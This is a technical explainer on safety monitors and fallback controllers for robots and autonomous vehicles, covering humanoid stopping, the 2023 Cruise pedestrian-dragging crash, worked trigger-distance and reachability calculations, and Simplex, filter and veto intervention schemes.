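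A standing humanoid robot has no passive safe state, meaning one it can hold without power. A rigid pole with its weight 0.7 metres above the ground takes about a second to tip from a 3-degree lean to 45 degrees. A robot with unpowered knees would probably collapse sooner. Lying on the floor is a passive state, but the robot needs power and a working controller to get there without falling on anyone.

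Safety standards for machinery assume that a machine without power is harmless. For a humanoid, the safe state is a balanced stand, which lasts only while the robot's balancing software works. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

No standard yet covers the problem. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the standards for industrial robots do not cover the risks of moving around. The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, the Serbian standards institute (ISS) entry. ISO now lists it as a committee draft under consultation, so it still needs a wider enquiry and final approval before publication. It will apply to robots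 that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or wheels, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover household humanoids.

China is also at an early stage. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that the industry ministry had opened a week-long comment period on 3 December on plans for mandatory standards for humanoid robots. The plans include mechanical and electrical safety standards, which have not yet been written.

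In the meantime, a manufacturer can build conventional safety equipment around the robot. Ding and colleagues at Siemens did this with a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 metre space. A conveyor closed off most of the space, and a light curtain, which detects anything that crosses its beams, guarded the open side. When somebody broke a beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop walking and stand. The robot was also designed to stand still if the connection failed. It could not start again until an operator had cleared the area and confirmed the restart.

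The researchers used a Siemens emergency-stop system for ordinary machines to show which part of this chain engineers can certify. In that system, the part that detects the emergency has about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, and the part that evaluates the signal has 5. Together they fail dangerously about once in 170 million hours. The last link, a pair of switches that cut the power, also has a known failure rate. The humanoid's last link is its balancing software, which runs on a computer without a safety rating. Nobody has a failure rate for that software, so the rate for the whole chain is unknown. Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim that their cell as a whole meets the highest safety levels. They tentatively compare the robot's stop to category 1, but the stop is arguably closer to category 2 while the robot stands waiting with its motors on.

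A humanoid robot cannot always stop safely, even when its software works. If it freezes with one foot in the air and its weight moving forward, it may fall. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when a stop would work. Their fallback controller brings the robot to a standing pose with both feet on the ground and both arms raised. They took states that a real robot had passed through during a task, loaded them into a simulator and ran the fallback from each one. A run succeeded if the robot reached the standing pose in time without falling, hitting anything forbidden or exceeding a joint limit.

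Most of these runs succeeded, so they gave little information about where the danger begins. Sun and colleagues concentrated further simulations on states where the predictions had been poor, and trained a neural network to estimate the chance of a successful stop. The monitor could, for example, trigger a stop as soon as the estimate fell below 95%, before the robot reached a state from which no stop would work. The estimate can also show when an immediate stop would be premature and finishing the step first might be safer.

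The monitor was tested on a real G1, but it covers only a known task in a known environment. Ding and two colleagues, who also worked on this study, note in a later paper that the network gives a probability, not a certifiable guarantee. A simpler precaution would be to limit the robot's speed and stride so it can always stop within a step or two, though it would then get less work done.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

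On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and filed the findings with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

A human driver in the next lane had hit the woman and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped after 1.78 seconds. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again, with her underneath, and reached 7.7 miles per hour. It made its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

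The taxi was carrying out a fallback manoeuvre. Companies that develop self-driving cars call the safe state a minimal risk condition. To reach one after a collision, Cruise's software could either keep the taxi where it was or pull it over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the taxi had collided with, which side of it was hit and how severe the collision seemed.

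Exponent found no hardware failure or software malfunction. The fallback acted on wrong information about where the woman was. The software worked out the point of impact from its tracking data just before the collision, when the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. It therefore recorded a side impact, for which the response was to pull over. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The software had also failed to identify her consistently as a pedestrian, but this did not affect the response because the software treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

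The taxi also had no need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that when the taxi set off again, its software no longer took into account that the taxi had just run over a presumed pedestrian.

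In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that the term "minimal risk condition" is misleading, because the industry's definition requires only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk. He says a car should stay still after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath. Waiting briefly for remote staff would have helped, but they connected only when the taxi was already pulling over. Exponent likewise concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

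Pulling over can be safer than stopping in traffic, where a stationary car can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may also have influenced the design. The car would have ended up stationary either way, and the harm came from its movement between the two stopping places. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its systems and changed it so that the taxi would have remained stopped.

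Ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the problem in time. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven a little over 5 million. At those rates, the chance of even one such collision in that distance was about 5% to 39%. Engineers therefore have to look for such cases deliberately, for instance by simulating the fallback with a person in every position around and under the car.

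### Choosing between several fallbacks

Cruise's cars also had layered fallbacks for faults in the car itself, and the car attempted less when more of the system had failed.

| Degraded state | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something harmless | Carries on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Part of a safety system, with driving ability intact | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if needed, and returns for repair |
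| 3 | Enough to put normal driving at risk | Pulls over at the roadside and parks |
| 4 | Part of the main self-driving system | Slows to a stop on the secondary system, steering clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | The whole main self-driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

This arrangement limited the harm in October 2023. The trapped woman's body held the car back, a wheel slipped, and the mismatch in wheel speeds put the car into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact. The car took another three seconds to stop. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

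The table ranks fallbacks only by what the car can still do. Before the collision, the taxi was not in a degraded state and was able to pull over, so a ranking by capability would not have ruled that out. A fallback that involves movement therefore needs a second check, on whether the way is clear.

An example with invented figures shows how strict this check should be. Suppose that staying in the lane until help arrives carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash, and that pulling over is harmless unless somebody is under the car, in which case it will seriously injure them. Pulling over is then the better choice only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. The chance is almost certainly that low after a camera fault on an open road, but not after the car has hit something its software cannot identify, so in that case the car should stay put until a person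 has checked underneath.

A delivery robot might slow down when a sensor gets dirty, pull over to the edge of the pavement when a sensor fails, stop on the spot when it can no longer detect whether the way is clear, and shut down once it is stationary with its brakes on. Each of these layers should need less working equipment than the one before, and each needs a time limit. If the robot has not reached the edge of the pavement within, say, ten seconds, it should stop where it is. The order has to change on a road crossing because stopping there is dangerous, and the robot should finish crossing if it can still detect traffic. A humanoid needs an extra layer before shutdown, in which it sits or lies down under power.

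Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, similarly notes that stopping a factory robot midway through an action can create a risk of its own. He recommends withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random points in a task and checking its response against the approved plan. For a humanoid, those points should include the middle of a step.

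## Calculating when the monitor must step in

A fallback can bring the robot to a safe state only if it starts early enough. Derajić points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) that speed, heading and an obstacle's movement can make a collision unavoidable before the robot reaches the obstacle. A monitor that checks only whether the robot is breaking a limit now will therefore act too late. A monitor that acts much too early will keep interrupting useful work.

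### States from which nothing can help

The safe set is smaller than the constraint set because it leaves out states from which the fallback controller cannot prevent a violation. Hobbs and colleagues also define the viability kernel, the largest safe set that any controller could achieve. It consists of all the states from which some sequence of commands will keep the robot within its limits indefinitely.

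Their standard example is a vehicle moving along a line towards a wall. Control engineers call this a double integrator, because adding up the acceleration over time gives the speed, and adding up the speed gives the position. The wall is at position 0, and the vehicle's position x1 is negative in front of it. Its speed x2 is positive when it is approaching, and its acceleration can be anything between −1 and 1. Full braking from speed x2 takes a distance of x2²/2, and the distance available is −x1. An approaching vehicle is therefore safe if

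x2²/2 ≤ −x1, which is the same as −2·x1 − x2² ≥ 0.

If the vehicle is standing still or moving away, any position in front of the wall is safe.

In metres and seconds, a vehicle 2 m from the wall and travelling at 1.5 m/s scores 4 − 2.25 = 1.75, so it can still stop in time. At the same speed 1 m from the wall, it scores 2 − 2.25 = −0.25. It needs 1.125 m to stop, so it will hit the wall. The highest safe speed at 1 m is √2, or about 1.41 m/s.

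Full braking stops the vehicle in the shortest distance on a straight line, so the states that pass this test make up the viability kernel. A fallback that brakes half as hard needs 2.25 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, so the vehicle 2 m from the wall is outside its safe set, although harder braking could still save it. If a fallback can only brake, its safe set also excludes states from which the robot could steer around the obstacle.

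If the vehicle 2 m from the wall accelerates as hard as it can, its score falls from 1.75 to zero in only 0.27 seconds. A monitor that checked every half second could rate the vehicle safe at one check and detect an unavoidable crash at the next.

### A trigger distance for a rover

A real monitor also has to allow for delays and measurement errors. Suppose a rover is driving towards a wall at 1.5 m/s and its monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds. The primary controller can accelerate the rover at up to 1 m/s². The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, during which the speed stays constant, and then slow the rover at 1 m/s². The distance sensor may be wrong by up to 0.1 m.

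In the worst case, the primary controller commands full acceleration just after a check. Before the next check, the rover travels 1.5 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.155 m and reaches 1.6 m/s. While the brakes respond, it travels another 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 m. Braking takes 1.6²/(2 × 1) = 1.28 m. Adding 0.10 m for the sensor brings the total to 1.855 m, so the monitor must trigger the fallback as soon as a check shows that distance or less.

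| Part of the trigger distance | 1.5 m/s, check every 0.1 s | 3 m/s, check every 0.1 s | 1.5 m/s, check every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the next check | 0.155 m | 0.305 m | 0.875 m |
| Until the brakes respond | 0.32 m | 0.62 m | 0.40 m |
| Braking | 1.28 m | 4.805 m | 2.00 m |
| Sensor error | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Total | 1.855 m | 5.83 m | 3.375 m |

Braking accounts for 69% of the distance at 1.5 m/s and 82% at 3 m/s. Its share rises because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Brakes twice as strong would shorten the distance by 0.64 m at 1.5 m/s and 2.4 m at 3 m/s, whereas a perfect sensor would shorten it by only 0.1 m.

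Checking every 0.5 seconds instead of every 0.1 adds 1.52 m to the required distance. Slightly less than half of that is the extra distance the rover covers before the next check, and an equal amount comes from longer braking, because the rover has had time to reach 2 m/s. Checking more often than ten times a second gains little, since even continuous checks would require 1.525 m.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* contains a machine-checked proof of this kind of rule. It shows that a robot will never hit a stationary obstacle if it brakes whenever the distance is not greater than

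v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv),

where v is the speed, b the braking strength, A the greatest acceleration and ε the longest time between control decisions. Without an upper bound on that time there would be no guarantee, because the control program might never run. For the rover, the formula gives 1.435 m, the sum of 0.155 and 1.28.

The proof's ε is meant to include actuator delays. Setting it to 0.3 seconds and adding the sensor error gives 2.215 m instead of 1.855 m, because the formula then assumes the rover keeps accelerating while the brakes respond. The smaller figure is valid only if the motors stop driving the rover as soon as the monitor steps in.

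A monitor that receives the next command can often allow more than a monitor designed for the worst case. If the command is to hold the speed at 1.5 m/s, the rover needs only 0.15 + 0.30 + 1.125 + 0.10 = 1.675 m. The same calculation can give a maximum speed for a known distance. A rover whose sensor detects walls up to 4 m away should not drive faster than about 2.4 m/s, because above that speed it would detect some walls too late.

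### Slippery ground and moving obstacles

The brakes may slow the rover at 1 m/s² on dry concrete but not on wet grass. If the wheels slip and it slows at only 0.5 m/s², the trigger distance at 1.5 m/s grows from 1.855 to 3.135 m. A monitor still set to 1 m/s² could let the rover hit the wall at about 1.1 m/s. Slopes matter even more with such gentle braking. On a 5-degree descent, gravity cancels 0.86 of the 1 m/s², and the braking distance alone rises from 1.28 to nearly 9 m.

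The usual remedy is to give each uncertain quantity a range and require the safety condition to hold across all of it. According to Hobbs and colleagues, checking the extremes is often enough. Suppose the full braking of the vehicle in front of the wall can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The weakest braking gives the condition −x1 − x2² ≥ 0. At 2 m from the wall and 1.5 m/s, the score is 2 − 2.25 = −0.25, so a state that was safe with known braking no longer counts as safe.

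Such a guarantee holds only while the real robot stays within the assumed range. A wider range is less likely to be exceeded but causes more nuisance trips. At 1.5 m/s, a rover that always allowed for wet grass would start its fallback about 3.1 m from every wall, even on dry concrete, where 1.9 m would be enough. It might be better for the monitor to measure grip as the rover drives and adjust the range, if it can do so reliably.

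If an obstacle can move, the monitor must add the distance it could cover before the rover stops to the trigger distance. The rover above needs up to 0.1 + 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.9 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 2.85 m in that time, which raises the trigger distance to 4.7 m. For a cyclist approaching at 5 m/s, the trigger distance is 11.4 m.

Even then, the only guarantee is that the rover will be stationary if the cyclist hits it. The 2016 proofs also cover a stricter requirement, passive friendly safety, under which the robot must also leave others enough room to stop. A cyclist who reacts within a second and brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs another 10 m, so the rover would have to start braking when the cyclist was about 21 m away. A rover that applied this rule to everyone on a busy street would hardly move. Assuming people will keep to their side of the path would shorten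 the distance, but then the guarantee would depend on their doing so.

### Computing the safe set in advance

A robot that turns, skids or swings an arm has no simple stopping formula. Engineers can instead compute a safe set before switching the robot on, so the monitor only has to check whether the current state lies inside it.

One way to find such a set is to look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that, much like energy, falls while the fallback controller is running. If the robot starts with a value below some threshold, it cannot later exceed the threshold under the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues take a vehicle whose fallback acts like a damped spring and pulls it back to a central point. Its position x1 and speed x2 must both stay between −1 and 1. They use the function

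V = 1.2·x1² + 0.2·x1·x2 + 1.1·x2²,

which falls at a rate of 0.2·x1² + 2·x2². Every state with V up to 1 is within the limits, so these states form a safe set.

A computer can evaluate V almost instantly, but the set covers only 69% of the permitted states. For example, at position 0.9 and speed 0.3, V is 1.125, so the monitor would treat the state as unsafe even though the fallback would turn the vehicle back at a position of about 0.94.

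A barrier certificate is less restrictive, because the quantity may rise and fall inside the safe set as long as the fallback keeps it from dropping below zero. The score −2·x1 − x2² from the wall example is a barrier certificate. If the vehicle's acceleration is u, the score changes at a rate of −2·x2·(1 + u). Under full braking, u is −1, so the score stays constant until the vehicle stops. A monitor can leave the primary controller in charge until the score drops below a small positive threshold, then start the fallback.

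Finding such functions is the hard part. Optimisation software can search for them if the robot's equations of motion are polynomials, but this takes a moderate to high amount of computation. For complicated robots, the search may fail or return a set much smaller than the viability kernel.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability approximates the kernel itself. It lays a grid over the possible states and gives each grid point a starting value equal to its distance from breaking a limit. It then works backwards in time. At each step it assumes the best command and the worst disturbance, such as a gust of wind, and lowers a point's value if the robot would move to a state with a lower value. The points whose values stay positive are those from which the robot can stay safe for the period the calculation covers.

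The drawback is that the grid grows rapidly with the number of variables. With 51 points per variable, a vehicle on a line has two variables and 2,601 grid points. Four variables require 6.8 million points, and the twelve commonly used to describe a drone's motion require about 3 × 10²⁰. Each moving obstacle enlarges the grid further, because its position and heading are also variables. If the tyres turn out to have less grip than the calculation assumed, the stored set is wrong and the program has to compute it again.

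### Simulating the fallback in every cycle

A monitor does not need the whole set if it simulates the next command and then the fallback in every cycle. Each added variable adds one equation to update at every time step, instead of multiplying the number of grid points by 51. If the load or the grip changes, the monitor only has to change a number in the simulation.

The monitor must repeat the simulation in every cycle, and long forecasts are less accurate. Engineers can combine simulation with advance computation. If they have already computed a large set of recoverable states, the simulation can end as soon as the simulated robot enters that set.

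A plain simulation follows a single path, so it does not allow for uncertainty. Hobbs and her co-authors explain that, for many systems, one can instead simulate the highest and lowest possible values of every variable together. This doubles the number of equations and produces a box that is certain to contain the robot, as long as the disturbances stay within their assumed range. The box may be larger than necessary, which again causes nuisance trips. According to Lin and colleagues, forward reachability calculations like this can also handle slip angles and tyre forces.

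A monitor that simulates the fallback can also stop a robot that was in no danger. Suppose a rover is following a curve around a post, and its fallback brakes in a straight line. At some points on the curve the fallback would hit the post, so the monitor intervenes, even though the rover would have passed the post safely by staying on the curve. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, trace this problem to judging safety by the fallback's path instead of the primary controller's.

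Model Predictive Shielding considers switching to the fallback only after the next cycle, while a method called gatekeeper also tries later switching times. Gatekeeper could determine that the rover can safely follow the curve for another second and brake once it is past the post. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the primary controller alone in every state in which Model Predictive Shielding does, and possibly in more. If no new plan passes, gatekeeper keeps the previously approved plan, according to *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025). However, the monitor must predict what the primary controller will do in the next second, which may be difficult with a learned controller.

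The F-16's ground collision avoidance system also uses simulation. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled and pulled up now, and starts that manoeuvre when the path, with a buffer, meets the terrain. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, so all the margins for uncertainty had to fit into that window. The window could probably be wider for a warehouse rover, since an unnecessary stop does little harm, but too many stops would still make the rover useless.

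### Fast enough for the robot's own computer

Hamilton-Jacobi calculations have typically taken minutes to hours, so engineers did them in advance. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) present a program for graphics processors that solves small problems in milliseconds. Their three-variable test involves two vehicles, each moving at 5 m/s. The program finds every position and heading from which one vehicle could get within 5 m of the other in the next two seconds, however the other steers.

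| Problem | Grid points per variable | Workstation | Embedded computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables | 51 | 8.9 ms | 28.9 ms |
| Four variables | 31 | 16.4 ms | 53.9 ms |
| Four variables | 51 | 222 ms | not reported |

At 28.9 milliseconds per update, an embedded computer could update the three-variable set about 35 times a second. The computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Weekly and Bayen treat four as the limit. *SCRAMPPI* (2026) reports that an older program for graphics processors took 9.69 seconds on a five-variable model of a robot slipping on ice. A rover moving at 1.5 m/s would travel more than 14 m in that time.

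Weekly and Bayen suggest that a car could keep recomputing its safe set to match the current grip of the road, but they have not yet tested this on a robot whose conditions change. Their results also depended on the numerical settings. In the four-variable problem, their unsafe set was at first about 7% smaller than that of a standard program, mainly because the two programs treated the edge of the grid differently. An unsafe set that is too small makes the monitor step in too late, so these settings need careful checking.

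For robots with more variables, Derajić trained neural networks in advance to estimate the result from the obstacles currently in view. One of the methods handles models with up to 13 variables. The network starts from the distance to the nearest obstacle and can only subtract from it, so it cannot label the inside of a detected obstacle as safe. It can still subtract too little and miss a collision that has become unavoidable. In tests on ground robots and drones, the networks avoided collisions better than rules based on distance alone, but they don't provide the guarantee of a full calculation.

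Forecasting a box around the robot requires much less computing power. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, ran such forecasts on eight outdoor drones, each carrying a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer. Every half second, each drone computed a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next 4 seconds, allowing for 1.5 m of GPS error, and sent the box to the others by radio. If two boxes overlapped, the drones braked and hovered. In the tests, the ground station ordered all the drones to fly to the same point, and none collided.

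The forecast improves with computing time. The program first covers the 4 seconds in a single step, which gives a box that is much too large, then repeatedly halves the step length and recalculates until time runs out. In one comparison, boxes computed for two drones in 1 millisecond overlapped and would have caused a nuisance trip, while boxes computed in 50 milliseconds did not overlap. Phillips and his co-authors chose a limit of 5 milliseconds because further calculation shrank the box by less than the GPS error.

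In the first flights, the program took up to 16 milliseconds, three times its limit. It began another round whenever any time was left, and each round took nearly twice as long as the one before. The researchers changed it to estimate how long the next round would take before starting it, which brought the worst case down to 5.3 milliseconds. On a robot with a faster control cycle, such an overrun could have made the check miss its deadline. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) says that guaranteeing a worst-case computing time on small processors is a major challenge for this kind of monitor.

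For the drones, radio was a bigger problem than computing. The check took about 500 milliseconds, 300 to 500 of which was spent sending the boxes, and a drone at its top speed of 10 m/s covers 5 m in half a second. In the second round of flights, the slowest messages took between 1.9 and 2.8 seconds. On average, only about 60% of messages arrived. If losses were independent, four messages in a row from the same neighbour would go missing about 2.6% of the time, leaving a drone without fresh information for 2 seconds, or 20 m at top speed. The margin therefore has to cover late and missing messages as well as braking, and the monitor should arguably brake the drone if a neighbour's forecast expires before a new one arrives.

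## Choosing how the monitor intervenes

When a command would take the robot out of its safe set, the monitor can switch to the fallback controller, change the command by the smallest amount that keeps the robot safe, or veto the command and let the primary controller choose another. All three can keep the robot within its limits, but they differ in how abruptly the robot moves and how much of its task it completes.

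### Switching to the fallback

In every control cycle, a Simplex monitor calculates the state the robot would reach if it followed the primary controller's next command for one cycle. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise, the fallback controller's command goes to them instead.

In the wall example, the vehicle is now 2 m away and approaching at 1 m/s, so its score, −2·x1 − x2², is 3. The primary controller commands full acceleration of 1 m/s², and the monitor checks ten times a second. One cycle of acceleration would lower the score to 2.58, so the monitor allows the command. Half a second later, the vehicle is 1.375 m from the wall and moving at 1.5 m/s, with a score of 0.5. Another cycle of acceleration would lower the score to −0.12, so the monitor switches to full braking. If the fallback keeps control, the vehicle stops 25 cm from the wall.

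The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor unlatched if it returns control as soon as the danger has passed. With a latched monitor, the fallback stays in control until the robot meets a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular position or a person's approval. The F-16's ground collision system is latched and continues its recovery until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. Phan, Grosu and colleagues explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in early Simplex systems, a primary controller that had triggered the fallback stayed off until somebody switched it back on.

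Unlatched monitors can chatter, or switch rapidly between accepting and overriding the primary controller's commands. Suppose a rover has a speed limit of 1 m/s and its primary controller always commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². At 1 m/s, the monitor rejects the command and brakes the rover to 0.9 m/s. In the next 0.1-second cycle, accelerating would only bring the rover back to 1 m/s, so the monitor accepts the command. It has to brake again one cycle later, so it switches ten times a second. According to Hobbs and her co-authors, chatter can wear out motors, interrupt other components and make a ride unpleasant.

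The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses one threshold for taking control and a more cautious one for returning it. If the monitor returns control only once the rover has slowed to 0.5 m/s, it switches twice a second instead of ten times, but the rover's average speed falls from 0.95 to 0.75 m/s.

### Handing control back safely

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) built hand-back, the return of control from the fallback to the primary controller, into a programming framework for robots. Its monitor switches to the fallback if any possible commands could take the robot out of the safe set within two checking intervals. It returns control only when the robot is in a smaller region, from which no commands could do so in that time. The primary controller therefore cannot cause a violation before the next check, whatever commands it issues. The fallback must be able to bring the robot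 into this smaller region eventually, or the primary controller would never regain control.

The researchers tested the framework on a drone that flew between four points. The drone took 10 seconds on average with the primary controller alone, which risked collisions, and 24 seconds with the fallback alone. It took 14 seconds when the monitor switched between them.

Desai and colleagues also ran 104 hours of simulated flight. The fallback averted 109 potential failures, and the primary controller was in control more than 96% of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In each case the monitor had triggered the switch, but the computer did not run the fallback in time. The safety proof depends on every component running on schedule, which the ordinary operating system in the test did not guarantee. They believe a real-time operating system would prevent these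 crashes.

Phan and colleagues used the time under the fallback to improve the primary controller, a neural network that steers a simulated rover. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over about 41 cm from an obstacle and returns control at 81 cm. While the fallback is in control, the network keeps outputting commands, which the program simulates but does not carry out. The program trains the network with a heavy penalty for dangerous commands.

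After about 71,000 such updates, they tested the network without the monitor from 1,000 starting points. Runs with a dangerous command had fallen from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target had risen from 865 to 970. Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining concentrated on situations the rover got into. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

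### Using a fallback that nobody has proved safe

A conventional Simplex system needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance. Such a proof is difficult for robots with complicated motion, and requiring one rules out some of the best planning methods. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof with a check in every cycle.

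The primary controller proposes a command. An unverified fallback planner then builds a plan that begins with this command and ends in a state the robot can stay in, such as standing still. The monitor simulates the plan to check that the robot would stay safe throughout and indefinitely afterwards. If so, the monitor stores the plan and sends its first command to the motors. If the plan fails this check, or the check takes too long, the robot carries out the next command of the previously stored plan.

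The safety argument is by induction. The robot starts with a plan that is safe forever. In each cycle, the monitor either continues that plan, whose remainder is still safe, or replaces it with another that has passed the same check. The robot therefore always has a safe plan, even if both controllers are wrong. The argument depends on a correct monitor and an accurate model of the robot.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists Black-Box Simplex as safe only if the fallback can recover from every state that counts as safe. Requiring a plan to be safe forever is meant to ensure this, and checking that requirement can be the difficult part. For example, Mehmood and colleagues accept a plan for several robots only if the robots' final straight-line paths never cross.

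A monitor that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but useless. A second theorem, called transparency, therefore gives three conditions under which the primary controller keeps control throughout: the robot could recover from each of the controller's commands, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real planners will sometimes miss a safe plan, which causes a nuisance trip but no danger.

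In one simulation, twelve robots on a circle had to cross to the opposite side. The monitor fell back on a stored plan ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum allowed distance of 1.7. In a similar test with seven robots, a check that allowed for sensor errors or disturbances took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

A second study simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The fallback planner used neural networks from a collision avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. The study set a minimum separation of 1,500 feet and compared using these networks directly with using them inside Black-Box Simplex.

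| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone forced much larger detours. With fifteen, the margin was only half a foot. That is enough when the monitor's model is exact, as it was in this simulation, but real aircraft would need a larger buffer. They might also need a faster program. The program simulated each aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the monitor made a decision every two seconds, so one processor simulating all fifteen in turn could cover only about 7 seconds of flight between decisions.

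Later work, including gatekeeper, has focused on when to switch. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* used trial and error to learn the switching rule, and found safe rules for simulated vehicles following a leader among obstacles.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A filter leaves the primary controller in charge but adjusts its commands. The most common type uses a control barrier function, a score h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In every cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

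choose u to minimise (u − u_desired)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h.

Here u is the command sent to the motors, u_desired is the primary controller's command, and α is a positive number called the gain. The condition limits how fast the score may fall. The score may fall quickly deep inside the safe set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge.

For the vehicle in front of the wall, h = −2·x1 − x2² and the condition becomes −2·x2·(1 + u) + α·h ≥ 0. While the vehicle is approaching the wall, this is the same as

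u ≤ α·h/(2·x2) − 1.

At 2 m from the wall and 1 m/s, x1 is −2, x2 is 1 and h is 3. With α = 1, the upper limit is 3/2 − 1 = 0.5, so the filter halves the command for full acceleration. The switching monitor would let the same command through unchanged. The table continues the example, with the primary controller commanding full acceleration throughout. The switching monitor is latched, and the filter recalculates continuously.

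| Time | Switching: acceleration | Switching: speed and distance left | Filter: acceleration | Filter: speed and distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 m/s² | 1.00 m/s, 2.00 m | 0.50 m/s² | 1.00 m/s, 2.00 m |
| 0.5 s | −1 m/s² | 1.50 m/s, 1.38 m | −0.14 m/s² | 1.06 m/s, 1.47 m |
| 1 s | −1 m/s² | 1.00 m/s, 0.75 m | −0.40 m/s² | 0.92 m/s, 0.97 m |
| 2 s | 0 | stopped, 0.25 m | −0.52 m/s² | 0.42 m/s, 0.29 m |

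After two seconds, both vehicles have covered about 1.7 m. The switching monitor went directly from full acceleration to full braking, while the filter limited the speed to about 1.07 m/s and braked at only about half strength. The filter's disadvantage is that it changed a command that posed no immediate danger. With a gain of 4/3 or more, it would have let the first command through but would have had to brake harder later. Engineers can use the gain to choose between early, gentle intervention and late, abrupt intervention.

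Full braking always satisfies the condition in this example, so the filter can always find a command. This holds only because the score describes states from which the vehicle can still stop. The filter would not work with distance to the wall as the score, because the rate at which that distance changes depends on the current speed and not on the command. Engineers therefore still have to find a safe set first. If they have no formula for one, the filter can simulate the fallback in every cycle and work out how each possible command would change the simulated path.

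With one limit and one motor command, the solution is the smaller of two numbers. A robot with several of each needs a program that solves quadratic optimisation problems. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a fallback controller in case that program finds no solution.

### Vetoing the command

The third option lets the primary controller choose a safe command. It is easiest to apply when the controller picks from a short list. Suppose the vehicle can accelerate at 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1 m/s², and is moving at 1.5 m/s, 1.375 m from the wall, the point at which the switching monitor began to brake. Full acceleration fails the check, but 0.5 m/s² passes with a score of 0.04, so the controller may still speed the vehicle up. If it does, only full braking passes one cycle later, and the vehicle stops 2 cm from the wall.

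A veto interferes less than switching but can leave almost no margin. Engineers have to prove that at least one safe command always remains. The monitor also needs a deadline after which it uses the fallback, in case the controller keeps proposing commands that fail the monitor's check.

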